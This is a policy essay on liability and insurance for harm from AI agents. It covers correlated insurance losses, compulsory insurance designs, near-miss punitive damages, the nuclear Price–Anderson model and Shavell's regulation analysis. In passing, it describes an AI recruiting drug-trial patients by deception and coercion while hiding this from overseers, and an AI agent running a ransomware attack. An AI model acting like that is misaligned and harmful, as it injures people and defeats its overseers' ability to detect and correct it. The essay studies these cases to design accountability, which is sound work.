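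The insurer still has to find the danger. Many insurers price AI policies by simulating how often a system makes mistakes, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. If they test one agent at a time, they will miss failures that appear only in groups, like those of the teams that wrote the sepsis program. An insurer could test its customers' agents together in a simulated market, but this would cost far more than a questionnaire.

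Insurers also don't have a good record with losses nobody has thought of. In Trout's case studies, life insurers coped fairly well with Covid-19 because they had long included pandemics in their models, but business-interruption insurers had not realised how exposed they were and lost heavily. Trout replies that markets and governments didn't foresee the lockdowns either. That is a fair defence, but it gives no reason to expect insurers to forecast emergent harm better than a regulator would.

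### When claims arrive together

Covering many interacting agents also exposes an insurer to more claims than it can pay. Insurance depends on pooling many customers' losses. Each customer's loss is unpredictable, but if the losses are independent, the average over thousands of customers is very stable. An insurer can then charge each customer a little more than the average loss and almost never run out of money.

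Suppose an insurer has n policies, each policy's yearly loss has standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely it varies), and the correlation between any two policies' losses is ρ. The standard deviation of the average loss is

σ√((1−ρ)/n + ρ)

With 10,000 policies, the result is 0.01σ if losses are independent (ρ = 0) and about 0.22σ, some 22 times as much, if ρ is only 0.05. With 20,000 policies, the first figure falls to 0.007σ, but the second stays at about 0.22σ because it can never fall below σ√ρ.

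Even a correlation of 0.05 between deployers' accidents can expose an insurer to a disastrous loss. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of causing $100,000 of harm. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, a fund of $15 million would practically never run out. Now suppose all the deployers use the same AI model, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a fault that makes every one of them cause an accident at once, for a total of $1 billion in harm. If each deployer's total risk is still 1%, the correlation is about 0.05.

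The shared fault adds only $500,000 a year to expected claims, a twentieth of the total. But if the fault occurs, the insurer owes $1 billion. If it costs 5% a year to keep $1 billion available, the insurer must collect another $50 million a year in premiums, five times its total expected claims. A global reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) could do this more cheaply, because the same capital could also cover hurricane losses, which seldom coincide with software faults.

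Insurers normally avoid correlated losses by selling in different regions and industries. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this is difficult when companies everywhere depend on a few cloud providers and a few AI models. For example, the same model may run agents for hospitals, hauliers and retailers. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), some of them employees of a Japanese insurer, also warn in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that many applications could fail if a single model does.

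Attackers can produce the same effect. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, describe what the security firm Sysdig believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent took more than 600 actions, corrected its own mistakes within seconds, and destroyed a company's database. It got in through a known flaw that already had a patch, and credentials that nobody had ever changed. Thousands of companies have similar weaknesses, and an agent could attack them all at little cost.

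Interaction can link claims even when the agents run on different models, because one agent's error becomes another's input. In the chlorine leak, one accident would produce claims against three companies. An insurer that covered all three would pay the neighbour's full damages, however a court divided them among the companies.

An insurer could use its prices to weaken some of these links. A deployer has no reason to care how many others use the same model, but its insurer does, and could charge more to cover agents that run on the most popular one. Some deployers would then switch to other models, which would be a mistake if those models were less safe.

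### The market in late 2026

The Hindustan Times reports that, according to the insurance broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor explicitly excludes them. Insurers have begun to make their policies explicit, partly by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms for much of the US market, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since 1 January 2026 and is considering more, including one for AI agents.

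It is unclear how many deployers have lost cover. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted Verisk's exclusion or a broader one. But the Hindustan Times says only that AIG and Chubb, two of the largest, have the option to use it, and AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically. An insurer may therefore have the exclusion on file without putting it in any policy. Some W. R. Berkley policies go further, with an "absolute" exclusion, quoted by Afroze, for any claim about the use, deployment or development of AI.

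Brokers, who are paid to find cover for clients, have objected to insurers excluding AI. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that this would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

Specialist policies exist, but their limits are small compared with the worst losses. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout lists Testudo, Armilla AI, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, among the start-ups competing in this market.

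Deployers have more choice of insurance than they did. The insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, due to go on sale on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, it can cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, misdirected payments, runaway usage charges, and other people's claims for injury or property damage. It might not cover the chlorine leak, in which every agent stayed within its authority. The warehouse company would have to persuade its insurer that choosing a bay next to the acid was an "unsafe" output.

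A compulsory scheme couldn't let insurers choose what to exclude, because a deployer could then comply with the law by buying a policy that didn't cover its agents. But if the law forbids exclusions, some insurers will stop selling, and a deployer that can't find cover can't legally operate. Insurers then decide who may run agents, as a licensing authority would. They would tend to be too strict, because they pay for the harm an agent does but receive only a premium, however much good it does.

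Compulsory insurance would also achieve little unless deployers were liable for harm, because they would otherwise have no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticise the report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

### Cover that victims already have

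An injured person's health insurer usually pays for treatment. If the injurer's liability insurer also pays, people have bought two policies against the same injury, one directly and one through higher prices. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, thinks this duplication seriously weakens the case for strict liability. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability for commercial distributors of AI would greatly increase the duplication, and could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off even if it made AI safer than negligence liability would.

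Whether strict liability leaves people better off depends on how much harm it prevents. If it adds $20 million a year to premiums and prevents $15 million of harm, people are worse off. Less money is wasted if the health insurer can recover its payment from the liability insurer, though recovering it also costs money.

Relying on victims' own insurance would do little to prevent harm. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that health insurers don't ask which products their customers use, so they neither charge users of dangerous products more nor press the makers to improve them. The neighbour's health insurer doesn't know what is in Z's warehouse, but Z's liability insurer can send somebody to inspect it.

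Geistfeld's objection is strongest for injured customers, because they pay for the company's liability insurance in the price of the product. It is weaker for the neighbour, who bought nothing from X, Y or Z, and for losses that few people insure against, such as a restaurant losing a weekend's sales because two purchasing agents bought all its supplier's stock. A compulsory scheme could reduce the duplication by excluding medical bills that the victim's own insurer has already paid, but deployers would then have less reason to prevent injuries.

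### Who should have to insure

Proposals for compulsory AI insurance differ mainly in whom they cover and for how much. Weil and colleagues would require it for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms. David Sacks, an investor on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers play a looser role by helping to enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. An insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors if employees had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement.

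Trout compares two mandates. The first, broad and shallow, would require many developers and deployers to insure against many kinds of harm, up to about $100 million each, and would let insurers exclude what they like. He expects insurers to compete for this business, make only a modest effort to study the risk beforehand, and wait to learn from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and so bring in no outside judgement.

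Trout prefers a narrow and deep mandate. Only the few developers of the most advanced models would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes, but for at least $2 billion. The law would ban captive insurers and forbid the usual exclusions, including one for systemic risks from the widespread use of AI agents. An insurer with that much at stake on a few customers would have to study how such a disaster might happen instead of waiting for claims.

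The ordinary market would probably not supply this cover. Insurers told Trout that a few companies might sell limits of a few hundred million dollars, at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects no offers above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If that failed, he would force insurers to provide the cover jointly, as happened with nuclear power. A mutual would not obviously benefit his employer, though any mandate would increase demand for people who can price AI risks.

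Trout's design doesn't fit a proposal that makes deployers pay first. There may be thousands of deployers, most of them small, and their insurance would have to be broad and fairly shallow. Trout thinks insurers would do little to make such deployers more careful, and that a broad mandate would achieve almost nothing. That seems too harsh where deployers have few assets. Victims would receive money they otherwise wouldn't, and even a crude premium would stop people from running agents that aren't worth their risk.

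Afroze proposes something between the two, modelled on the mutual clubs that insure shipowners. Developers and deployers would have to join their sector's pool once they passed a threshold, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year. The first pools would cover finance, healthcare and human resources. Safer members would contribute less. Victims would claim from the pool without having to prove fault or identify the responsible member, and the pool could later recover the money from negligent members. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

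This would spare victims much of the difficulty of tracing a harm to its source. But agents from different sectors interact. The chlorine leak involved a retailer, a haulier and a warehouse, which might belong to three different pools or to none. The thresholds would also exempt the smallest deployers, who are the least able to pay.

The comparison with shipping is weakest for correlated losses. The clubs insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share any claim above $10 million, which works because ships rarely sink at the same time. If every sector used the same AI model, all the pools could need to draw on each other at once.

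A law could instead divide the risk by its cause. Deployers would carry a modest amount of cover for ordinary accidents, and the developer would carry much more for faults in the model itself. In the example with 10,000 deployers, this would leave their insurer with $9.5 million a year of nearly independent claims, which it could pool. The $1 billion loss would fall on the developer's policy, well within Trout's $2 billion. After each accident, the two insurers would have an incentive to blame each other, so the law would have to make one of them pay the victim first.

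Some correlated losses would fit neither policy. If thousands of agents that each worked properly reacted to each other's prices and crashed a market, as the trading programs did in 2010, no model would be faulty, and the deployers' insurers would face all the claims at once. The platform where the agents traded might be the best party to insure against such a crash, since it can see the whole market and pause it.

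## What can liability do about losses that no payment repairs?

Money can compensate a restaurant for lost sales when two AI purchasing agents leave it without supplies for a weekend. But some losses exceed what any deployer, developer or insurer could pay. Others are limited but irreversible, such as a death, a leaked secret or the extinction of a species. In the worst cases, no courts or claimants would survive, so damages could not be awarded.

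### Deaths, secrets and species

Damages can't compensate a dead person, but they can still give a deployer a reason to prevent deaths. The law only needs to set an amount that the deployer expects to pay. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

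In Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that when someone is killed in the United States, the victim's estate can claim for losses before death, such as hospital bills and pain, and certain relatives can claim for their own losses. In almost every state, nobody can claim for what the life was worth to the victim. If a delivery robot instantly kills a retired woman with no dependants, its owner may owe little more than the cost of her funeral. Weil wants states to change this by statute. Until they do, even strict liability will give deployers too little reason to prevent deaths.

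The loss of a secret is also hard to price. If one firm's purchasing agent passes a supplier's secret recipe to a rival's agent, the firm can pay for the supplier's lost profits and a court can order the rival to stop using the recipe, but neither remedy makes the recipe secret again. A patient's medical history has no market price, so a court has very little to guide it in choosing a sum.

A lost species may have no owner who can sue. For example, AI irrigation agents on several farms might drain the only stream where a certain fish lives. US oil pollution law lets public authorities claim the cost of restoring damaged wildlife, and a statute on AI could do the same. But nobody can restore an extinct fish, so a court would have to decide what its existence was worth, with no second chance to correct a figure that was too low.

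### Losses beyond anyone's means

If a disaster cost trillions of dollars, even the largest developers couldn't pay the damages, and insurance wouldn't help much. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, a policy that size would cover 1,000 deaths.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the more profitable release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. A negligence rule would give it more reason to be careful, as it would for smaller firms.

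Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Weil points out that if it were quick and painless, a literal reading of current law would put the damages at zero. The prospect of their own deaths gives a developer's owners far too little reason for caution. Weil compares a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with a 50% chance of making $100 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to the world is $80 billion, even without counting future generations, while the expected profit is $50 billion. At the same value per life, the deaths of 1,000 owners and managers add only $10,000 to the firm's own expected loss.

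### Paying for the disaster after a near miss

Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make firms pay for such disasters before they happen, through punitive damages in smaller cases. His main example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces some people and hides this from its overseers. The patients fall ill and sue. The firm that deployed the system presumably thought it was trustworthy, so it could not have been sure that a failure would be this limited. Weil would make the firm pay for the worse outcomes it risked as well as for the patients' injuries.

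Suppose a deployment carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is $10 million of expected uninsurable harm. It also has a 1% chance of a near miss, meaning an accident that the firm can pay for but that comes from the same danger. If the firm is to expect to pay the full $10 million, the extra award after a near miss must be

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would halve the award and save the firm $5 million on average, so the firm would pay up to $5 million for it.

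Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the deployment. If the near miss in the example does $5 million of harm to one plaintiff, CT is 1% of that, or $50,000. CP is then 100 times CT, so the award is 100 times $10 million, or $1 billion as before.

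The award is too small if the court estimates CT after the accident from the harm the system has actually done, as Weil suggests. In the example, CT would then be $5 million and the award only $10 million, so the firm would expect to pay $100,000 instead of $10 million. Weil's figures for the drug trial have the same problem. He assumes a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and awards the 100 patients a total of $2 billion, which equals the expected harm. That award is large enough only if a near miss was certain. If a near miss had a 10% chance, the firm expected to pay only $200 million.

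The last part of the formula, EP/EA, compares how much precautions against different accidents also reduce the uninsurable risk. EP is an elasticity, the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury by 1%. For precautions that halve the expected injury, EP is 1 if they also halve the uninsurable risk and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

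For example, the drug-trial system might have a 0.5% chance of deceiving its overseers and a 0.5% chance of miscalculating a dose, with $5 million of harm in either case. If the elasticities are 1 for deception and 0.2 for the dosing error, the average is 0.6. The formula then sets the award at $1.67 billion for deception and $333 million for the dosing error, instead of $1 billion for each. The firm still expects to pay $10 million in all, but it has more to gain from preventing deception, the accident that resembles the disaster.

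### Who estimates the risk

A jury would have to decide the likelihood and severity of a disaster that never happened. Weil suggests that evaluators test the system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it and the chance that it would do so if capable. If these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the expected harm from all the routes gives a minimum for the total, because the evaluators will have missed some routes.

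Weil concedes that this estimate is difficult, but argues that regulators need it too and must make it earlier, before the system has failed in a revealing way. The jury's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because N is the risk that a reasonable person would have seen before deployment, and the jury may use the failure only as evidence of what the firm should have known. This definition creates a larger problem for emergent harm. If no reasonable deployer could have foreseen how its agents would interact with other firms' agents, N excludes that danger, and the firm pays nothing extra for it.

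Weil also told Filan that jury awards can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because firms respond to the award they expect on average. This works only if firms can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $100 million or $1.9 billion, an average of $1 billion. A firm with $1 billion in assets would pay only $550 million on average, because it couldn't pay more than $1 billion of the larger award.

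### Fewer warnings without more safety

A firm could also reduce its bill by preventing near misses without making a disaster less likely. It might train its system never to deceive patients in drug trials while leaving it just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. Weil's formula partly prevents this, because the award rises as near misses become rarer. The table shows what happens if the expected uninsurable harm stays at $10 million and the firm can pay at most $20 billion.

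| Chance of a near miss | Extra award | What the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 0.05% | $20 billion | $10 million |
| 0.01% | $100 billion | $2 million |
| 0% | none | nothing |

As long as the chance of a near miss is at least 0.05%, the firm saves nothing on punitive damages by suppressing near misses. Below that, the award exceeds the firm's assets, so each near miss it prevents saves it money without making the world safer. Weil acknowledges that firms might fix the small failures without solving the large one.

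Hiding a near miss may be easier than preventing one. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing what their systems have done, and an extra $1 billion in liability would make this worse. He suggests that legislatures consider additional damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. These damages would have to be very large. If a firm would owe $1 billion for admitting a near miss, and investigators uncover only one in five hidden near misses, the firm can expect to save money by hiding it. That would change only if the firm owed a total of at least $5 billion when caught.

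Some disasters may come without warning. Filan worries that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replies that for liability to deter firms, they need only expect a near miss to be likely, and that some systems will fail early because they are short-sighted or attempt more than they can achieve. But he accepts that if near misses are unlikely, his proposal won't deter the disaster and other policies will have to.

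The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that some dangerous failures cause only limited harm. Under Weil's proposal, a jury could have considered how likely OpenAI's agents had been to attack a target where the harm would have been greater, such as a hospital or a power grid. However, Hugging Face has not sued, and punitive damages require a plaintiff who has suffered compensable harm.

### What the Constitution allows

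In the worked example, the firm pays $1 billion on top of $5 million in compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1. Weil's figures for the drug trial give the same ratio. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

The earlier *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is more favourable to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, which includes almost everyone an AI disaster would have killed.

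Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, so a firm that is only strictly liable wouldn't owe them. Weil doesn't expect courts to drop this requirement, but state legislatures could. He thinks a statute would partly answer the constitutional objection by giving firms fair warning. It would not clearly remove the limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages or on punishing harm to others.

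Weil also suggests paying part of the award into a fund for AI safety. This would avoid giving each patient in the drug trial $20 million for a $100,000 injury, but it would not make the total easier to justify.

### When the award bankrupts the firm

Near-miss damages work fully only if the firm can pay N divided by the chance of a near miss. On the earlier figures, N is $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, so with a 1% chance of a near miss, the award must be $8 trillion. A firm that could pay at most $20 billion would expect to pay only $200 million, or 0.25% of the expected harm. The proposal could therefore work for very unlikely trillion-dollar disasters, but it falls far short for even a tiny risk of extinction.

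The compulsory insurance in Weil's proposal wouldn't close this gap. No insurer could cover $8 trillion, so requiring that much coverage would amount to a ban. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurance cover punitive damages, so a statute would have to allow it before insurers there could pay smaller awards.

The prospect of a ruinous award may also make the firm more dangerous before the verdict. Ramakrishnan writes that a developer expecting bankruptcy might "gamble for resurrection", for example by racing to release a riskier model that could earn enough to save it. If the gamble fails, the firm loses little more than it would have lost anyway. He is discussing damages for harm that has happened, but a firm facing an extra award for a near miss would have the same temptation.

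### A near miss among several parties' systems

Weil told Filan that a victim might be able to sue every firm that contributed to an AI system. But splitting a punitive award weakens each firm's incentive to prevent harm, as it does with ordinary damages. Suppose the $10 million of expected uninsurable harm comes from two deployers' agents interacting, and either could prevent it for $6 million. If they share the $1 billion award equally, each expects to pay $5 million, so neither spends the $6 million.

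Each deployer could instead pay the full $1 billion, with most of it going to the state. The deployers might then hide the near miss together or wait for each other to act, as they might with double payments for ordinary accidents.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when a reactor accident could have cost far more than any utility could pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment by capping what each operator could owe.

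The Act sends claims to the operator's insurance, an arrangement called channelling. That insurance also covers other companies that might be liable, such as the reactor's builder, so victims don't have to find out whose part failed before they can be paid. After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up most defences based on how careful they were, which makes their liability close to strict.

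Two layers of insurance provide the money. Each site carries $500 million of private cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) for injury, property damage and some environmental clean-up. If claims exceed that, the operators of all the country's commercial reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Operators owe these contributions, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident, and pay them in annual instalments.

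The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, whose operators could contribute $15.0 billion. The site's own insurance would bring the total to $15.5 billion. The Research Service also mentions a possible 5% surcharge, which would raise the total to about $16.3 billion, consistent with the regulator's figure of more than $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond the cap. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims can't know in advance how much they would get.

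The second layer gives an operator little reason to be careful itself, because an operator with one reactor would pay only about 1% of a $15.5 billion accident through that layer. An AI deployer that shares damages with many others is in a similar position. But each operator may also have to pay for the others' accidents, so they all have a reason to watch each other.

They do so partly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO sent them to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to join INPO. ANI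 sends its own engineers to inspect plants and gives the engineers' reports and recommendations to its customers.

Scholars whom Trout cites consider INPO very effective. However, the government also inspected and licensed every plant during these years, so we can't tell from the safety record how much the insurers and INPO contributed. Trout attributes INPO's success partly to the constant threat of government action.

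### Copying it for AI

Trout would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable to the victims, and developers would have to carry insurance. He expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they release models that others hold back. With compulsory insurance, they would pay premiums based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own.

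He also argues that regulation by insurers should work unusually well for such risks. No single insurer could cover them, so insurers would have to pool their money. Because the pool would have no competitors, no rival could benefit from its safety research and no customer could avoid an inspection by switching insurers.

The comparison with nuclear power is less close when harm arises among many parties' agents. Price–Anderson puts the cost on the operator, who resembles the deployer of an AI system, whereas Trout puts it on the developer, who resembles the reactor's builder. Channelling claims to deployers would fit the liability proposal better, but thousands of small deployers could not watch each other closely or contribute $158 million each. By contrast, there are only 95 reactors to inspect, and the owner of each has a valuable plant to lose.

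The cap is also a subsidy. If a reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the expected harm would be $10 million a year. With a $16 billion cap, the industry would expect to pay $1.6 million of that, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $8.4 million. Weil rejects this model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, and that regulators knew how to make reactors safe but don't know how to make very capable AI safe.

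Trout replies that liability always has a limit, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. A cap well above the firm's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would make the firm pay for more of the risk than unlimited liability without insurance would. He also thinks that a cap much above roughly $200 billion would only reduce activity, without making firms more careful, and that premiums should stay affordable because AI may benefit everyone greatly.

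His point about assets is right, but one of the main reasons to prefer strict liability is that it reduces excessive activity, so losing that effect is a real drawback. The $200 billion is also 400 times the largest policy that Trout, in his later work on insurance, expected the private market to offer.

For losses beyond private insurance, Trout proposes in a companion paper that the government insure developers for a premium. Under the early Price–Anderson Act, the government similarly promised up to $500 million per nuclear accident on top of private insurance. The fee depended on the reactor's power instead of its safety, so it gave operators no reason to be careful. If the premium instead equalled the expected harm, a developer would pay $10 million for a deployment with $10 million of expected uninsurable harm. On average, it would pay the same if it faced a 1% chance of a $1 billion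 award.

Unlike damages, the premium would discourage developers from risking even a disaster that came without warning and left no survivors, because they would pay it beforehand. But the government would have to estimate the risk of every such deployment in advance. Weil told Filan that nobody can yet do this well enough to set a tax on risky AI systems, and the same is true of a premium.

### Harm with no single event

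Near-miss damages and nuclear insurance both depend on an identifiable accident. Harm from interacting agents might instead build up through thousands of small decisions. Suppose several hundred clinics use scheduling agents that compete for hospital scans. Each agent makes reasonable bookings, but together they delay check-ups, and cancer deaths in the region rise from 100 to 110 a year. Each death has about a 9% chance of being one of the extra ten. No family can show that the agents probably caused its loss, so the deployers pay nothing.

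If deaths rose to 250, the chance that the agents had caused any given death would be 60%. All 250 families might then recover in full, although the agents had caused only 150 of the deaths. A court could avoid both errors by awarding each family damages in proportion to that chance. With 110 deaths, each family would receive one eleventh of its loss, and the deployers would pay for ten deaths in total. But somebody would first have to notice the increase and rule out other explanations, and by then the time limit for suing might have passed.

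The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that deals with part of this problem. The bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 or more deaths from one event or over any 12 months. An AI model that caused two deaths a week would pass that threshold within a year, but one that caused one death a week never would. Victims could sue for up to six years after discovering their injury. But the bill exempts deployers, and the families in the example would still have to prove that a developer's model had caused the deaths.

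Some slow harms are even harder for a court to trace. Weil (2024) gives two examples in *The limits of liability*. AI systems can spread misinformation, and a developer's published research can help its rivals catch up, which leads the leading developers to hurry and take less care. He accepts that liability can't realistically deal with either.

In his interview with Filan, Weil compares AI with climate change. A victim of climate change would have to sue the whole world, but governments can easily count tonnes of carbon dioxide and tax them. He expects the opposite for AI, because victims can often identify the system that harmed them but nobody has a good unit of risk to tax. Slow harm from interacting agents may be hard both to trace and to tax. But where agents compete through a shared booking system or marketplace, the operator can count their requests. Once somebody had found that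 the number of requests was the problem, a small fee for each request would discourage excessive use better than a lawsuit would.

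## Does liability replace regulation or need it?

Making deployers pay for harm would greatly reduce how much regulators have to forecast, but regulation would still be necessary. Compulsory insurance and a duty to keep logs are themselves rules that apply before any harm occurs. Other rules might be worth having wherever liability is weak. Shavell's 1983 model shows when a government should use both liability and regulation.

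### A low standard backed by liability

Suppose every firm must spend at least a required amount on care and must also pay for any harm it does. A firm then spends the required amount or the amount that its liability makes worthwhile, whichever is larger. The best policy in Shavell's model depends on how much limited assets and missing lawsuits weaken liability:

- If firms can pay for all harm and victims always sue, liability alone is best.
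- If liability is somewhat weaker, the best policy is liability plus a standard that is lower than the regulator would set without liability. This does better than either one alone.
- If liability is very weak, no firm would spend more than the standard anyway, so adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

The standard can be lower in the second case because liability already makes the more dangerous firms spend more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set the standard to suit the least dangerous firms, which would otherwise spend less.

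The table gives Shavell's three examples. The last three columns show the average cost of care plus expected harm per firm, calculated from his formulas.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 |

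The $70 standard affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and the $76 standard affects only those that could cause less than about $31,000. In the last row, the best standard is the one the regulator would choose without liability, and liability adds nothing.

Combining liability with regulation helps very little here, because regulation alone already comes within about $1.50 of the best possible average. In the first row, adding the standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per firm, and in the second row, the combination is 8 cents better than regulation alone.

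But Shavell's regulator knows exactly how care affects the chance of an accident, and a regulator of interacting agents doesn't. Suppose the regulator mistakenly sets the standard at $70 for the firms in the first row. The average cost is about $120 without liability but still $94.73 with it, because most firms facing liability spend more than $70 anyway. If the regulator sets the standard at $100 instead, the average is $102.50 with or without liability. Liability can make up for a standard that is too low, but not for one that is too high. A regulator that can't predict what agents will do together therefore has good reason to require little and leave the rest to liability.

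That advice is less safe when many deployers have almost no assets. Shavell assumes that every firm has the same assets. Suppose instead that half the firms can pay in full for any harm they cause, the other half own $1,000 each, and victims always sue. Liability alone then costs an average of about $345 per firm. Adding the best standard, about $84.60, lowers that average to about $96. This standard is almost as high as the best one without liability. Compulsory insurance could allow a lower standard if insurers check how careful their customers are.

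### When courts make mistakes

The economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion about negligence in 1990. Firms that are unsure what standard a court will apply may take too much care or too little. A minimum safety standard can correct for too little care, and it should again be lower than it would be without liability. Strict liability avoids this uncertainty, but firms may still be unsure how a court will decide who caused the harm.

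Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms that take the right amount of care but fear that a court will wrongly find them negligent. Some may give up a useful activity, and the loss to society is serious if the activity does much more good than the firm is paid for, as with some new medicines. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a regulator examine firms beforehand and reduce or remove the liability of those it considers safe.

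Strict liability can drive out useful activities even if courts make no mistakes. Suppose an agent that fills cancelled hospital appointments is worth $100 to society, but its deployer earns only $15 from it. It also causes $20 of expected harm that no precaution would prevent. A strictly liable deployer would switch it off, and society would lose $80.

The government could instead pay the deployer a subsidy of $5 or more and leave the liability in place. Weil prefers this approach for AI because a subsidy can go to projects that benefit other people, whereas excusing firms from liability also rewards dangerous projects. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that subsidies are impossible. They argue that the taxes to fund them do their own damage and that every firm would claim to be doing good. Their case for protecting firms from liability is much weaker wherever the government can identify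 useful activities and pay for them.

### Centrepiece or supporting part

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should play a "subsidiary" role, filling the gap until proper regulation exists and supporting that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

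They see advantages in liability. Courts can adapt to a new technology case by case, a company would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and the threat of damages gives firms a reason to do more than the rules require. But they think lawsuits are too slow. A claim can take years to reach judgment, and because most cases settle, courts get few chances to develop the law. They also worry that the companies most eager to release AI models will be those that most underestimate the danger, and that the threat of damages won't restrain a company that doesn't expect to cause harm.

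Weil replied that tort law should be the centrepiece. He sees the main problem as an externality, meaning that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them, and liability makes them pay. Regulators would have to estimate the risks earlier than a jury does. They can also require only precautions that somebody has already invented, whereas a strictly liable company has a reason to look for new ones. Because courts are slow, he wants legislatures to announce strict liability in advance, since companies respond to the damages they expect.

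Both sides agree that AI companies understand their systems better than regulators do, that existing tort law can't deter disasters too large for a company to pay for, and that legislatures should clarify the law. Neither expects lawsuits to deal with election interference.

Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues disagree about whether companies that expect to pay for harm will take sensible precautions without being told to. Weil thinks AI companies facing liability would very likely adopt any practice that was clearly worth requiring. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect some companies to misjudge the risk, so they want rules that bind every company whatever it believes. Weil would address this problem with compulsory insurance, which brings in an insurer who is more cautious than the developer. He admits this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

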